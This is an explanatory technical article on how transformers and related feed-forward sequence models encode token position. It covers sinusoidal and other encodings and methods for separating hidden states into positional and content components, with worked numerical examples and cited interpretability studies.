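# How Feed-Forward Sequence Models Encode Position, and How It Can Be Separated from Content

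## Why does a feed-forward sequence model need to be told the order of its inputs?

A sequence model computes an output from a list of items whose order matters, such as the words of a sentence or the notes of a melody. Most sequence models today are neural networks, either recurrent or feed-forward. A recurrent network processes the items one at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next, so the order of the items determines the order of its steps. A feed-forward sequence model has no such memory. It applies the same weights at every position, and the positions exchange information only through attention (explained below) or another non-recurrent operation. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, is feed-forward.

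A transformer therefore has to get information about order in some other way. Designers usually supply a positional encoding, a signal that marks each input's place, and many also restrict which positions may exchange information. The numbers inside the network then combine information about an item's position and its content, and researchers who want to understand such networks try to separate the two.

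### From words to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The embedding of "dog" is the same wherever the word appears in the text. The network passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and the vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state.

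Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total at each position the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer has two parts: a small network that works on each position separately, and attention, which is the only part that moves information between positions.

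Attention works as follows. At each position i the layer multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices and obtains a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives the alignment score of the pair, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, divide by the square root of the key's length d_k to keep it from growing too large:

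a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

The softmax function turns the scores of one query into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights:

w_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_m exp(a_im)

output_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

A transformer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask sets all other scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

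### With and without a memory

Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, built small translation networks that isolate the difference between the two kinds of model. In their recurrent networks the hidden state at step t follows

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t and F is a learned function, the same at every step. They then cut the connection from h_(t−1) and added a fixed vector p_t to each input, which gives

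h_t = F(x_t + p_t)

Without p_t, the second formula returns the same hidden state for "dog" at step 2 and at step 20, because only x_t and p_t can differ between steps. The first formula generally returns different states, because the memory it receives at step 2 differs from the memory it receives at step 20. A recurrent network can even track the passage of steps when the input is constant, since each application of F can move the hidden state to a new value. A transformer's attention brings in information from other positions, but no layer receives its own output from the previous step. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls the transformer a "feed-forward model that concurrently processes the entire sequence".

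That description seems odd for a chatbot, which produces its text one token at a time. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes generation as a series of separate calls. In each call, the program runs the transformer on the text so far, draws the next token and appends it. Only the text has to pass from one call to the next. To save computation, however, real systems store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache, and several authors conclude that a transformer with a cache is recurrent. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (2024) makes the claim in its title. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes the accumulated keys and values as an exact internal state, and *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) writes decoding as an update that takes the old cache and a new token and returns a new cache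 and an output.

This is mathematically correct, but the two kinds of state behave very differently. In an ordinary transformer, as *Bottlenecked Transformers* also notes, the update only appends the new token's keys and values, leaving old entries unchanged. A model with a causal mask computes the same entries when it reads the finished text in a single pass, which is how systems process a user's prompt according to *InfoFlow KV* (2026). The cache therefore changes how much computation is needed but not the activations. Vaswani and colleagues count a constant number of sequential operations for a self-attention layer, compared with a number proportional to the sequence length for a recurrent one. So a transformer has no vector that F updates at every step and that could serve as a clock. The number of cached entries does grow, however, and this is one clue to position that the causal mask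 makes available.

### Three words in two orders

Suppose a single attention head with no mask and no positional encoding processes the sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". To keep the arithmetic short, we set the embeddings to dog = (1, 0), bites = (0, 1) and man = (1, 1), use each unchanged as query, key and value, and omit the division by √d_k.

For "bites", the alignment scores are 0 with "dog", 1 with itself and 1 with "man". Softmax turns these into the weights 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, and the weighted average of the three vectors is (0.58, 0.84). In the reversed sentence, the three vectors and their scores for "bites" are the same. Only the order of the terms in the sum changes, so the result is again (0.58, 0.84). "Dog" gets (0.84, 0.58) in both sentences and "man" gets (0.79, 0.79), so the outputs don't show which one bit the other.

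Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) prove in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that a transformer block without a mask is permutation equivariant, which means that reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. They write this as f(XP) = f(X)P, where the columns of X are the input vectors and P is any matrix that reorders them. The block has this property because, as the example shows, scores depend on pairs of vectors and not on their places, the weighted sum ignores order, and the rest of the layer treats every position alike. Stacking layers preserves the property, since each layer receives reordered inputs and passes on reordered outputs. In "the dog saw the cat", the two occurrences of "the" start from the same embedding, so they have the same hidden state at every layer.

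A causal mask can make a transformer's output depend on word order even without a positional signal. Under the mask, "bites" averages over "dog" and itself in the first sentence and over "man" and itself in the second, so its output changes. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) is therefore too broad when it states the result for any transformer without a positional signal and concludes that no such model can solve a task in which order matters. Its proof assumes that every position can attend to every other, which a causal mask prevents.

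Experiments support the distinction between bidirectional and causally masked attention. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with bidirectional attention to fill in hidden words. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each blank, so lower is better. The models reached a perplexity of about 4 with any of three standard position encodings, but 147 without one. The causally masked models, however, did nearly as well without an encoding as with one.

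Adding a vector for each position makes the output in the unmasked example depend on word order. Let p_1 = (1, 0), p_2 = (0, 0) and p_3 = (0, 1). In "dog bites man" the inputs become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and the output for "bites" is (0.85, 1.58). In "man bites dog" they become (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all three scores equal 1, and the output is (1, 1). Yun and colleagues prove more generally that a transformer with trainable position vectors added to its input can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain as closely as desired. Their theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

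### The sinusoidal encoding and its successors

Vaswani and colleagues did not train the position vectors in their main model. They computed them from sines and cosines. For an embedding with d entries, the entries of the vector at position pos come in pairs, numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d/2 − 1:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(ω_i pos)

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(ω_i pos)

with ω_i = 1 / 10000^(2i/d)

Each pair is a point on a circle that moves by the angle ω_i with every step along the sequence. The fastest pair completes a circle in about six positions and the slowest in some 60,000. The fast pairs distinguish neighbouring positions but soon repeat, so the encoding relies on the slow pairs, which hardly change between neighbours, to distinguish distant positions.

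A shift in position has a simple effect on such a vector. By the addition formulas for sine and cosine, which *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) writes out for this encoding, a move of k positions gives

sin(ω_i (pos + k)) = cos(ω_i k) sin(ω_i pos) + sin(ω_i k) cos(ω_i pos)

cos(ω_i (pos + k)) = cos(ω_i k) cos(ω_i pos) − sin(ω_i k) sin(ω_i pos)

The new pair is the old pair rotated by the angle ω_i k. The coefficients depend on k but not on pos, so the same rotation leads from position 3 to position 5 as from position 103 to position 105. The dot product of two position vectors is therefore Σ_i cos(ω_i (pos − pos′)), which depends only on the distance between the positions and is largest when they are the same. If a head's query matrix applies the rotation for an offset of k, the position k places away gets the largest positional score.

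Vaswani and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about what a model would learn easily. Their comparison gives it little support, since learned position vectors produced nearly identical translation quality. They kept the sinusoids because the formula also gives vectors for positions beyond the longest training sequence.

Several other encodings are in use. A learned encoding, such as GPT-3's, replaces the formula with a table of vectors, one for each position, which are trained along with the other weights. A relative bias leaves the embeddings alone and adds a number to each alignment score according to the distance between the two positions. ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, while Google's T5 model learns the numbers. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position, so that their dot product depends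 on relative offset. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as widely adopted in state-of-the-art models.

### "Where" and "what" in one vector

When a model adds a position encoding to its input, the first hidden state at position t is x_t + p_t, the sum of a word vector and a position vector. The sum alone doesn't show how much of each entry came from the word and how much from the position, but anyone who knows the encoding can subtract p_t. A few layers later, the residual stream also holds the outputs of many heads and small networks, each computed from such mixtures, so subtracting the original p_t no longer removes all the positional information. Relative and rotary encodings never add a position vector to the stream, so there is none to subtract. This leaves open the question of which part of an activation encodes position and which part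 encodes content.

Researchers studying this question often use four tools. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Plotting the vectors along the first two or three of these directions can show the set's shape even when the vectors have hundreds of dimensions. Aitken and colleagues used it only for plotting, in networks where two or three directions held more than 90% of the variance on their simplest translation task. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property, such as position, from hidden states while keeping the network's own weights fixed. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but the network may not use it.

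Ablation directly tests whether a network uses part of an activation. The experimenter removes that part, by setting it to zero or to its average value, and measures how the network's output changes. If the altered activation is unlike any that occurred in training, the output may degrade for reasons that have little to do with the part removed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable property. They do not choose the properties in advance, so the same dictionary can contain directions that track position and directions that track words or topics.

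## How is an activation divided into a positional part and a content part?

The simplest method is to run a model on many texts and average its hidden states at one position, such as position 7. The words there vary from text to text, so most of what they contribute cancels or settles to a constant, while anything that happens at position 7 in every text stays in the average. Averaging over all occurrences of "dog" likewise keeps what the word contributes and removes the effect of its position. The papers that use this method compute the position average in the same way but divide up the rest differently. They also share a weakness, which is that some words occur more often at some positions, so averaging doesn't fully separate position from content.

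### Position mean, word mean and remainder

Aitken and colleagues start from the average hidden state at each position, the positional component. If h_(t,α) is the hidden state at position t of sequence α, then

μ_t = (1/M_t) Σ_α h_(t,α)

where the sum runs over the M_t sequences long enough to reach position t. They subtract μ_t from every hidden state and average what is left over all N_x occurrences of a word x, at any position in any sequence. This gives the content component of the word:

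χ_x = (1/N_x) Σ (h_(t,α) − μ_t)

Whatever the two averages miss goes into a remainder, Δh:

h_(t,α) = μ_t + χ_x + Δh_(t,α)

This equation holds for any network, because the remainder is defined as the hidden state minus the other two terms. The equation's usefulness depends on how large the remainder is and whether the two averages capture position and content.

Take two words, two positions and hidden states with two entries, and let every combination occur equally often:

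| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word A | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Word B | (1, −2) | (3, 0) |

The position means are (1, 0) and (3, 1). Subtracting them leaves (0, 2) and (0, 1) for A, and (0, −2) and (0, −1) for B, so the word means are (0, 1.5) and (0, −1.5). The remainder is (0, 0.5) for A at position 1 and B at position 2, and (0, −0.5) for the other two states. There is a remainder because moving from position 1 to position 2 raises the second entry by 2 for B but doesn't change it for A, whereas a sum of one vector per position and one vector per word would change it by the same amount for both.

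In most networks the remainder also contains context, since the hidden state at "dog" depends on the words around it. Small samples distort the remainder too. If a word occurs only once, its content component equals its single deviation from the position mean, so its remainder is exactly zero. The decomposition therefore seems to explain rare words better than it does, unless the researcher computes the averages on one set of texts and measures the remainder on another.

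Aitken and colleagues checked the size of the remainder by looking at all the hidden states of one input word. These states share a content component, so their variance must come from position or from the remainder. On a synthetic task with commands such as "run twice", subtracting the positional component removed 90% of this variance in a recurrent network with attention and 95% in a feed-forward network. On English-to-French translation, it removed only 8% in the recurrent network and 25% in the feed-forward one. The feed-forward result is more surprising because each encoder state in that network depends only on its own word and position. Context can't explain the remaining 75%, so it must come from an interaction between word and position or from a flaw in the averages.

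### When the sum is exact

The hidden state of that feed-forward encoder is F(x + p), where x is the word's input vector and p the position's. If F is linear, then

F(x + p) = F(x) + F(p)

and word and position contribute separately. Aitken and colleagues give this case as part of the motivation for their method, and say that the two components would then capture the effects of position and word exactly. That requires one more condition. Averaging F(x + p) at position t gives

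μ_t = F(p_t) + F(x̄_t)

where x̄_t is the average input vector of the words found at position t. If every position has the same mix of words, x̄_t is a constant x̄. The positional component is then F(p_t) plus a constant, the content component is F(x) − F(x̄), and the remainder is zero. The simplest of their tasks meets this condition, since the program that generates the data draws each word uniformly at random, whatever its position.

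Real networks are non-linear. The second entry in the example above could come from a unit that outputs its input but caps it at 2. Suppose word A adds 2 to the input and word B adds −2, while position 1 adds 0 and position 2 adds 2. For B, the output rises from −2 at position 1 to 0 at position 2. For A, the input rises from 2 to 4, but the output stays at 2 because of the cap. The gated cells in these networks contain functions that flatten large inputs similarly, so we should expect some interaction between word and position even without context.

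### Sequence means instead of word means

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, apply a different split to trained transformers. They take C sequences of T tokens each and write the hidden state at position t of sequence c, at any one layer, as

h_(c,t) = m + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_(c,t)

Here m is the average of all C × T hidden states, pos_t is the average at position t, minus m, and ctx_c is the average over sequence c, minus m. The positional component μ_t is therefore m + pos_t. ctx_c captures what the hidden states of one text have in common, such as its topic, but no term represents the individual word.

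The word's contribution ends up in the residual, as the table shows if its four hidden states come from the sequences "A B" and "B A". The overall mean is (2, 0.5), and the position terms are (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). "A B" has the average (2, 1) and "B A" has (2, 0), so the sequence terms are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The residual is then (0, 1.5) for A and (0, −1.5) for B in both sequences. These residuals equal the word means that the first method treats as the main content, and the sequence terms equal that method's remainders.

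By contrast, the two methods would give identical parts for the sequences "A A" and "B B", because each sequence contains only one word and each word appears in only one sequence. Ordinary text is closer to the first case, because a page on any topic contains many different words. Song and Zhong acknowledge that their residual is not negligible and contains information about specific tokens. When they study attention, they add the sequence term and the residual back together.

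Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, go straight to such a two-part version. They average 32,000 text samples of equal length at each position, call the result the positional vector, and call everything else the semantic vector. They apply the same split to queries, keys and values. The three vocabularies correspond as follows:

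| Part of the hidden state | Aitken and colleagues | Song and Zhong | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at a position | temporal component | global mean + positional basis | positional vector |
| Average for a word | input component | within the residual | within the semantic vector |
| Average over a sequence | within the delta component | context basis | within the semantic vector |
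| Leftover | delta component | residual | none |

### Two-way analysis of variance

Both of the longer decompositions resemble two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical technique for splitting a measurement according to two factors. An agronomist might write a crop yield as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the fertiliser, an effect of the soil, an interaction (some fertilisers work only on some soils) and noise. In the table of four hidden states, the factors are word and position. The squared distances of the states from their overall mean add up to 15, of which position accounts for 5, the word for 9 and the interaction for 1.

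Song and Zhong note the resemblance. Their factors are position and sequence. Each combination has exactly one hidden state, so interaction cannot be separated from noise, and the residual contains both. Aitken and colleagues use word and position as factors, so a combination such as "dog" at position 7 can recur in many texts. Averaging over those texts would separate the interaction from the effect of context, but they leave both in the remainder.

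The division of the 15 is unambiguous because every combination of word and position occurs equally often. Statisticians call this condition balance, and natural text doesn't meet it.

### Words that prefer certain positions

Cirrincione's theorem on learned position vectors assumes this lack of balance, with the average word embedding at each position differing from the average at any other. He explains that in English, position 1 usually holds a capitalised noun or a determiner, and position 2 a verb or an adjective. This is a problem for the averaging method because the second term in μ_t = F(p_t) + F(x̄_t) then changes from position to position, so the positional component contains content.

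The error can be large even when each hidden state is exactly the sum of a position vector and a word vector. Suppose the position vectors are (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the word vectors are (0, 2) for A and (0, −2) for B. Suppose also that A makes up 90% of the words at position 1 and 10% of those at position 2. The second entry averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 at position 1 and −1.6 at position 2, so the position means are (1, 1.6) and (3, −1.6). Subtracting them leaves (0, 0.4) for A at position 1 and (0, 3.6) for A at position 2. Since 90% of As are at position 1, A's word mean is (0, 0.72) instead of (0, 2).

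Most of the difference between A and B now appears in the positional component. Averaging by word first produces the opposite error, since A's mean hidden state is (1.2, 2) and B's is (2.8, −2), which makes position look like a property of the words. The shares of the total variance show how much depends on the order of the two steps:

| | As built | Position averaged first | Word averaged first |
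|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 20% | 71% | 3% |
| Word | 80% | 10% | 93% |
| Remainder | 0% | 18% | 5% |

(The columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Averaging by position first also gets the directions wrong. The example was built with word vectors perpendicular to the difference between the two position vectors, but the cosine between position 1's estimated offset from the overall mean and A's estimated content component is 0.85. These estimates would suggest that the network stores position and content along nearly the same direction.

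Song and Zhong's decomposition has the same weakness, although their data are balanced in position and sequence. It doesn't include the word as a factor, so a position's mean can also reflect the words that typically appear there. Dong and colleagues use the same average as their positional vector.

How serious this is depends on how the researcher cuts the texts. If each sequence is a sentence, position 1 always holds the beginning of a sentence, and its words are far from typical. If the sequences are windows cut at random from long documents, position 1 is as likely as any other to fall in mid-sentence, and the mix of words is nearly constant. Cirrincione writes that constant mixes do not occur in natural language, which is too strong for text cut in this way. He also supplies a measure that a researcher could use to check, the Hellinger distance between the word frequencies f_i and f_j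 at two positions:

d(i, j) = √( Σ_v (√f_i(v) − √f_j(v))² )

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 when the frequencies are identical and √2 (about 1.41) when the two positions share no words. In the example with 90% and 10%, it is 0.89.

### Separating word from position

One way to restore the balance is to average within each combination of word and position first, and then give every combination the same weight. In the example, this recovers the original vectors exactly. But it requires every combination to occur. The translation networks of Aitken and colleagues had a vocabulary of 30,000 words and sentences of up to 15 tokens, which makes 450,000 combinations, and many of them will be missing from any realistic sample.

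Joint regression requires less of the data than averaging in two steps. It fits one vector per position and one per word at the same time, choosing them to minimise the total squared error. In the example, the hidden states of A and B both change by (2, 0) between the positions, so the fit assigns that change to position, however rare the combinations are. If A occurred only at position 1 and B only at position 2, no regression could separate the effect of position from the effect of the word. A marker that opens every text creates this problem, because it always occupies position 1 and nothing else does. The regression also assumes that the contributions of word and position add. Where the two interact, its result again depends on the word frequencies.

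A third approach is to feed the model random tokens, so that every position has the same mix of tokens by construction. Song and Zhong did this with the language model BLOOM. They estimated that its positional vectors effectively occupy about 10.4 directions with random tokens, compared with 10.2 and 10.0 on two collections of ordinary text. The vectors also still changed smoothly from one position to the next. Word frequencies are therefore unlikely to have produced the vectors' overall shape. The test is weaker evidence about the individual vectors, since two sets can have the same dimension and smoothness but point in different directions. Random tokens are also unlike anything in the model's training data, so it may process them unusually.

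Sequence length can cause similar confusion. If every sequence had 15 words and an end marker, the marker would always be at position 16, and position 3 would always be twelve words before the last one. The average at position 3 could then reflect distance from the start or from the end. The simplest task of Aitken and colleagues uses lengths from 15 to 20, so neither relationship is fixed. However, the averages at late positions then come from fewer sequences, all of them long. If lengths are drawn uniformly, about a sixth of the sequences reach position 20. This doesn't matter when the words are random, but long sentences in natural text may differ from short ones in more than length.

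### Demixing in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem when single neurons respond to several things at once. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed recordings from animals doing various tasks. One dataset covered 832 neurons in monkeys that felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. Time within the trial corresponds to position in a text, while the stimulus and the monkey's decision correspond to content.

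Their method starts with averages, and they point out that this step is identical to factorial analysis of variance. It splits the matrix X of all recorded activity, after subtraction of each neuron's mean, into five terms:

X = X_time + X_stimulus + X_decision + X_stimulus×decision + X_noise

The first term is the average over all conditions at each moment. Unlike Aitken and colleagues, they include the interaction of stimulus and time in the stimulus term, because they expect every neural signal to change over time. In the table of four hidden states, the same choice would give A a content vector of (0, 2) at position 1 and (0, 1) at position 2, and leave no remainder.

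The second step goes beyond averaging. For each term X_φ the method finds a decoder D_φ, which compresses the full activity into a few numbers, and an encoder E_φ, which rebuilds the term from those numbers. It chooses the pair that minimises

‖X_φ − E_φ D_φ X‖²

The solution comes from an ordinary regression that predicts X_φ from X, followed by a principal component analysis of the predictions. The decoder can extract time, or position, from a single activation even when the stimulus or word is unknown.

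The table of four hidden states shows why that needs two separate directions. After subtracting the overall mean, the position means are (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5). Both lie along (1, 0.5), but a hidden state's dot product with this vector varies with the word. At position 1, it is −0.25 for A and −2.25 for B. The method's decoder instead uses only the first entry, which is −1 at position 1 and 1 at position 2 for both words. The encoder then multiplies this number by (1, 0.5) to rebuild the position mean.

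Unbalanced data also cause problems for this method. Kobak and colleagues illustrate this with two factors that each take two values. With ten data points in every combination, the two coordinates of the data are uncorrelated. With 100 points in two of the combinations and ten in the others, which is close to the 90% and 10% in the example above, the correlation is 0.8. To correct for this, they weight all combinations equally, so they need data for every one. In an experiment where rats classified mixtures of odours, Kobak and colleagues had to leave out the pure odours because the rats made almost no mistakes on them, so the combination of pure odour and wrong choice was missing.

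Across four data sets, signals that depended only on time accounted for 65% to 90% of the variance that wasn't noise. Most pairs of directions for different factors were close to perpendicular, although the method doesn't require it. Of the 277 pairs, 38 deviated significantly from perpendicular.

Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016), in *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, found a similar signal in monkeys reaching for targets. The largest component of the activity was nearly the same for all reaches (27 kinds in most data sets and 108 in one). It changed abruptly about 150 milliseconds before the hand moved, and the timing of this change predicted most of the variation in reaction time. More recently, *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* reported that the temporal structure of movement in walking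 monkeys also lies in a task-independent part of the activity.

Kaufman and colleagues also explain why an average alone would not have established their result. Suppose the activity in condition c consists of two signals, g_c sin(t) and h_c sin(3t), whose positive strengths g_c and h_c vary from condition to condition. Averaging over the conditions gives a clear curve in time. But no weighted sum of the two signals is the same in every condition, so the activity contains no shared component, only components with a shared shape. Similarly, if a language model's hidden states followed a similar curve in every text but with a different amplitude each time, the positional component would be a smooth curve that no single text follows. To rule this out, a researcher has to find a projection in which the individual texts coincide, as the reaches did in motor cortex.

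### Averages, probes and use

A linear probe for position has a decoder but no encoder. It finds a direction from which position can be read, which may not be the direction in which position changes the activation. In the table of four hidden states, a probe can rely on the first entry alone, although the position means differ in both entries. Kobak and colleagues illustrate a related problem with linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to train a linear classifier. Two of their three stimuli produce similar activity and the third produces very different activity, but the classifier's output spaces all three equally. A probe can therefore show that position is readable but misrepresent how the network arranges positions.

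Probes have the same problem with word frequency. Suppose the network in the additive example had no positional signal, so both position vectors were the same. A probe could still predict the position correctly 90% of the time from whether the word is A.

Averaging hidden states, like probing them, can reveal positional information without showing whether the network uses it. Dong and colleagues tested this in a version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, with rotary encoding. They removed the positional component of certain tokens inside the attention layers. Perplexity rose from 6.06 to 12.28 when they removed it from the first four tokens, but only to 6.24 when they removed it from positions 4 to 256. The model's predictions barely depended on attention having access to the component at those later positions, even though an average hidden state can be computed for each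 of them.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed part. Subtracting the whole positional component sets it to zero. Dong and colleagues instead subtracted only its deviation from the mean over all positions, which left the first four tokens with an average positional component, and perplexity rose above 1,000. Judging by the formulas, this change is milder because it keeps more of the original activation.

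## How does an added encoding steer attention in a network small enough to follow?

A positional component in the middle of a large language model can affect the output by many routes through the later layers. Aitken and colleagues built a translation network with only one attention step between input and output, so there is only one route to follow. Its attention depends on dot products between hidden states. Splitting both hidden states into position, content and remainder components shows which components produce each alignment score.

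### The attention-only network

The network has an encoder, which turns each input word into a hidden state, and a decoder, which writes the output one word at a time and receives its own previous word as input. Both consist of gated cells, the standard building blocks of recurrent networks, and follow the memoryless update h_t = F(x_t + p_t) with sinusoidal position vectors. With E for the encoder, D for the decoder and a zero in place of the memory, the hidden states are

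hᴱ_t = F_E(0, x_t + p_t)

hᴰ_s = F_D(0, y_(s−1) + p_s)

where t counts input positions, s counts output steps and y_(s−1) is the vector of the previous output word. The alignment score is a plain dot product, without query and key matrices:

a_st = hᴰ_s · hᴱ_t

The context vector is the average of the encoder states under the resulting softmax weights w_st:

c_s = Σ_t w_st hᴱ_t

Each possible output word has a learned readout vector. The output is the word whose readout vector has the largest dot product with c_s. In the French network, a constant for each word is added to its dot product before the comparison.

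The decoder's hidden state therefore affects the output only by setting the attention weights. Each encoder state contains no information about the other input words, so an output word can depend on more than one input word only through the attention weights.

Aitken and colleagues computed the position vectors with the formula of Vaswani and colleagues, but replaced the constant 10,000 with 50 or 100 because a value close to the sequence length improved performance. With 50, the slowest pair of entries repeats after about 270 positions instead of about 60,000. In the synthetic tasks, each word is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They applied a random rotation to the position vectors so that these would not line up with the word vectors.

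### Five tasks

The simplest task is one-to-one translation. The network receives a random sequence of 15 to 20 words from a vocabulary of three and replaces each word with its counterpart, so "B A C" becomes "2 1 3". Output word s always depends on input word s. In a second task, the network produces the same translation in reverse order. In a third, it outputs the input letters in alphabetical order, so the position it should attend to depends on which letters the input contains.

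Extended SCAN is closer to language. It is based on SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands and matching actions that Lake and Baroni published in 2018. Aitken and colleagues kept commands made from the words "run", "walk", "jump", "and", "left" and "twice", and joined them at random with full stops into sequences (15 to 20 words according to their main text, 10 to 15 according to their appendix). Most words translate one by one, but "run twice" becomes RUN RUN, "run left" becomes LTURN RUN, and "and" produces no output. Commands that combine two of these rules, such as "jump left twice", do not occur.

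The fifth task is English-to-French translation, using sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a corpus collected from the web. The network was trained on at most 1.9 million of the corpus's roughly 31 million pairs.

### The nine terms of an alignment score

Each hidden state is the sum of a positional component μ, a content component χ and a remainder Δh. The dot product of two such sums has nine terms:

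| | Encoder position | Encoder content | Encoder remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder position | μᴰ_s · μᴱ_t | μᴰ_s · χᴱ_x | μᴰ_s · Δhᴱ_t |
| Decoder content | χᴰ_y · μᴱ_t | χᴰ_y · χᴱ_x | χᴰ_y · Δhᴱ_t |
| Decoder remainder | Δhᴰ_s · μᴱ_t | Δhᴰ_s · χᴱ_x | Δhᴰ_s · Δhᴱ_t |

In the first layer of an ordinary transformer with an added encoding, the input is exactly a token vector plus a position vector, so the attention score expands into only four terms. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) uses this shorter expansion for a small transformer that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied.

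In one-to-one translation, eight of the nine terms nearly vanish. The decoder's content component and remainder are much smaller than its positional component, which makes the six terms in the lower two rows small. The encoder's remainder is negligible, and its content components are nearly perpendicular to the decoder's positional components. That leaves

a_st ≈ μᴰ_s · μᴱ_t

which is the same for every input. The encoder's positional components trace a curve as t increases, the decoder's trace a matching curve, and the two are most closely aligned at s = t. Step 7 of the decoder therefore attends mainly to position 7 of the encoder, whatever word is there.

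The network uses the content components to translate. For a vocabulary of N words, these components point to the corners of a regular figure with N corners, in this case a triangle. The readout for "1" points in nearly the same direction as the content component of "A", and the same is true of the other pairs.

In a small example, each hidden state has four entries, two for position and two for content. Positions 1, 2 and 3 have the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0), and the decoder uses the same vectors at steps 1, 2 and 3. The words A, B and C have the content vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The readouts for "1", "2" and "3" have these same vectors in their content entries and zeros in their position entries.

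For the input "B A C", the alignment scores at step 2 are 0, 4 and 0, and softmax turns them into the weights 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02. The context vector is then (0, 1.93) in its position entries and (0.95, 0) in its content entries. The readout for "1" scores 0.95 and the other two score −0.47, so the network correctly outputs "1".

Because the position and content vectors in the example are perpendicular, the word at a position does not change that position's alignment score, and the 1.93 in the context vector does not affect the choice of output word.

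However, near-perpendicularity alone is weak evidence that training separated the two, because the attention-only network's hidden states have 256 dimensions on this task, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine of only about 0.06. The matching curves and aligned readouts are stronger evidence, since random vectors would show neither.

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained to apply a series of functions to its input. The attention layer selects a token using position encodings as the query and key, and passes on the token itself as the value.

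### Zero-input trajectories and a decoder without words

If the encoding produces the positional components, they should appear even when there are no words. Aitken and colleagues replaced every input word of the trained network with the zero vector, which leaves F_E(0, p_t) in the encoder and F_D(0, p_s) in the decoder. They compared these zero-input trajectories with the positional components by dividing the length of the difference by the length of the original vector. (Their formula is written with the full hidden state h, but they describe it as a comparison with the positional components.) The averages over a sequence were:

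| Task | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one translation | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Extended SCAN | 0.11 | 0.15 |

So the averages over many texts are close to what the position vectors produce alone. The positional component also includes the words' average contribution, so the two match only if that contribution is small. The larger errors on extended SCAN may partly reflect word frequencies, because position 1 always holds a verb in that task and its average therefore includes some content.

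In a second test, on one-to-one translation, they removed the words from the decoder's input but left the encoder's input unchanged. The network still got 100% of the words right. Without the words, the decoder's state depends only on the step number, so its content component and remainder are exactly zero, as are six of the nine terms. The test therefore shows that the network doesn't need those six terms, while their small size only suggested it. Of the other three, the test doesn't cover the two that involve the encoder's content component or remainder.

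Aitken and colleagues do not report the opposite test, in which the decoder keeps its words but loses its position vectors. By the formulas, a decoder with neither would have the hidden state F_D(0, 0) at every step, so its attention weights and output word would never change.

The results did not depend much on the type of cell. Two other gated designs behaved similarly, and so did an ordinary tanh layer, which reached 100% accuracy on one-to-one translation and 98.8% on extended SCAN. The positional term still dominated the alignment scores after the researchers added learned query, key and value matrices, though they had to multiply the components by the query and key matrices before the curves matched.

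### Reversing the output

For the reversed task, Aitken and colleagues found the same arrangement with one of the two curves flipped. The decoder's first positional component aligns with the encoder's last, and the decoder's last aligns with the encoder's first.

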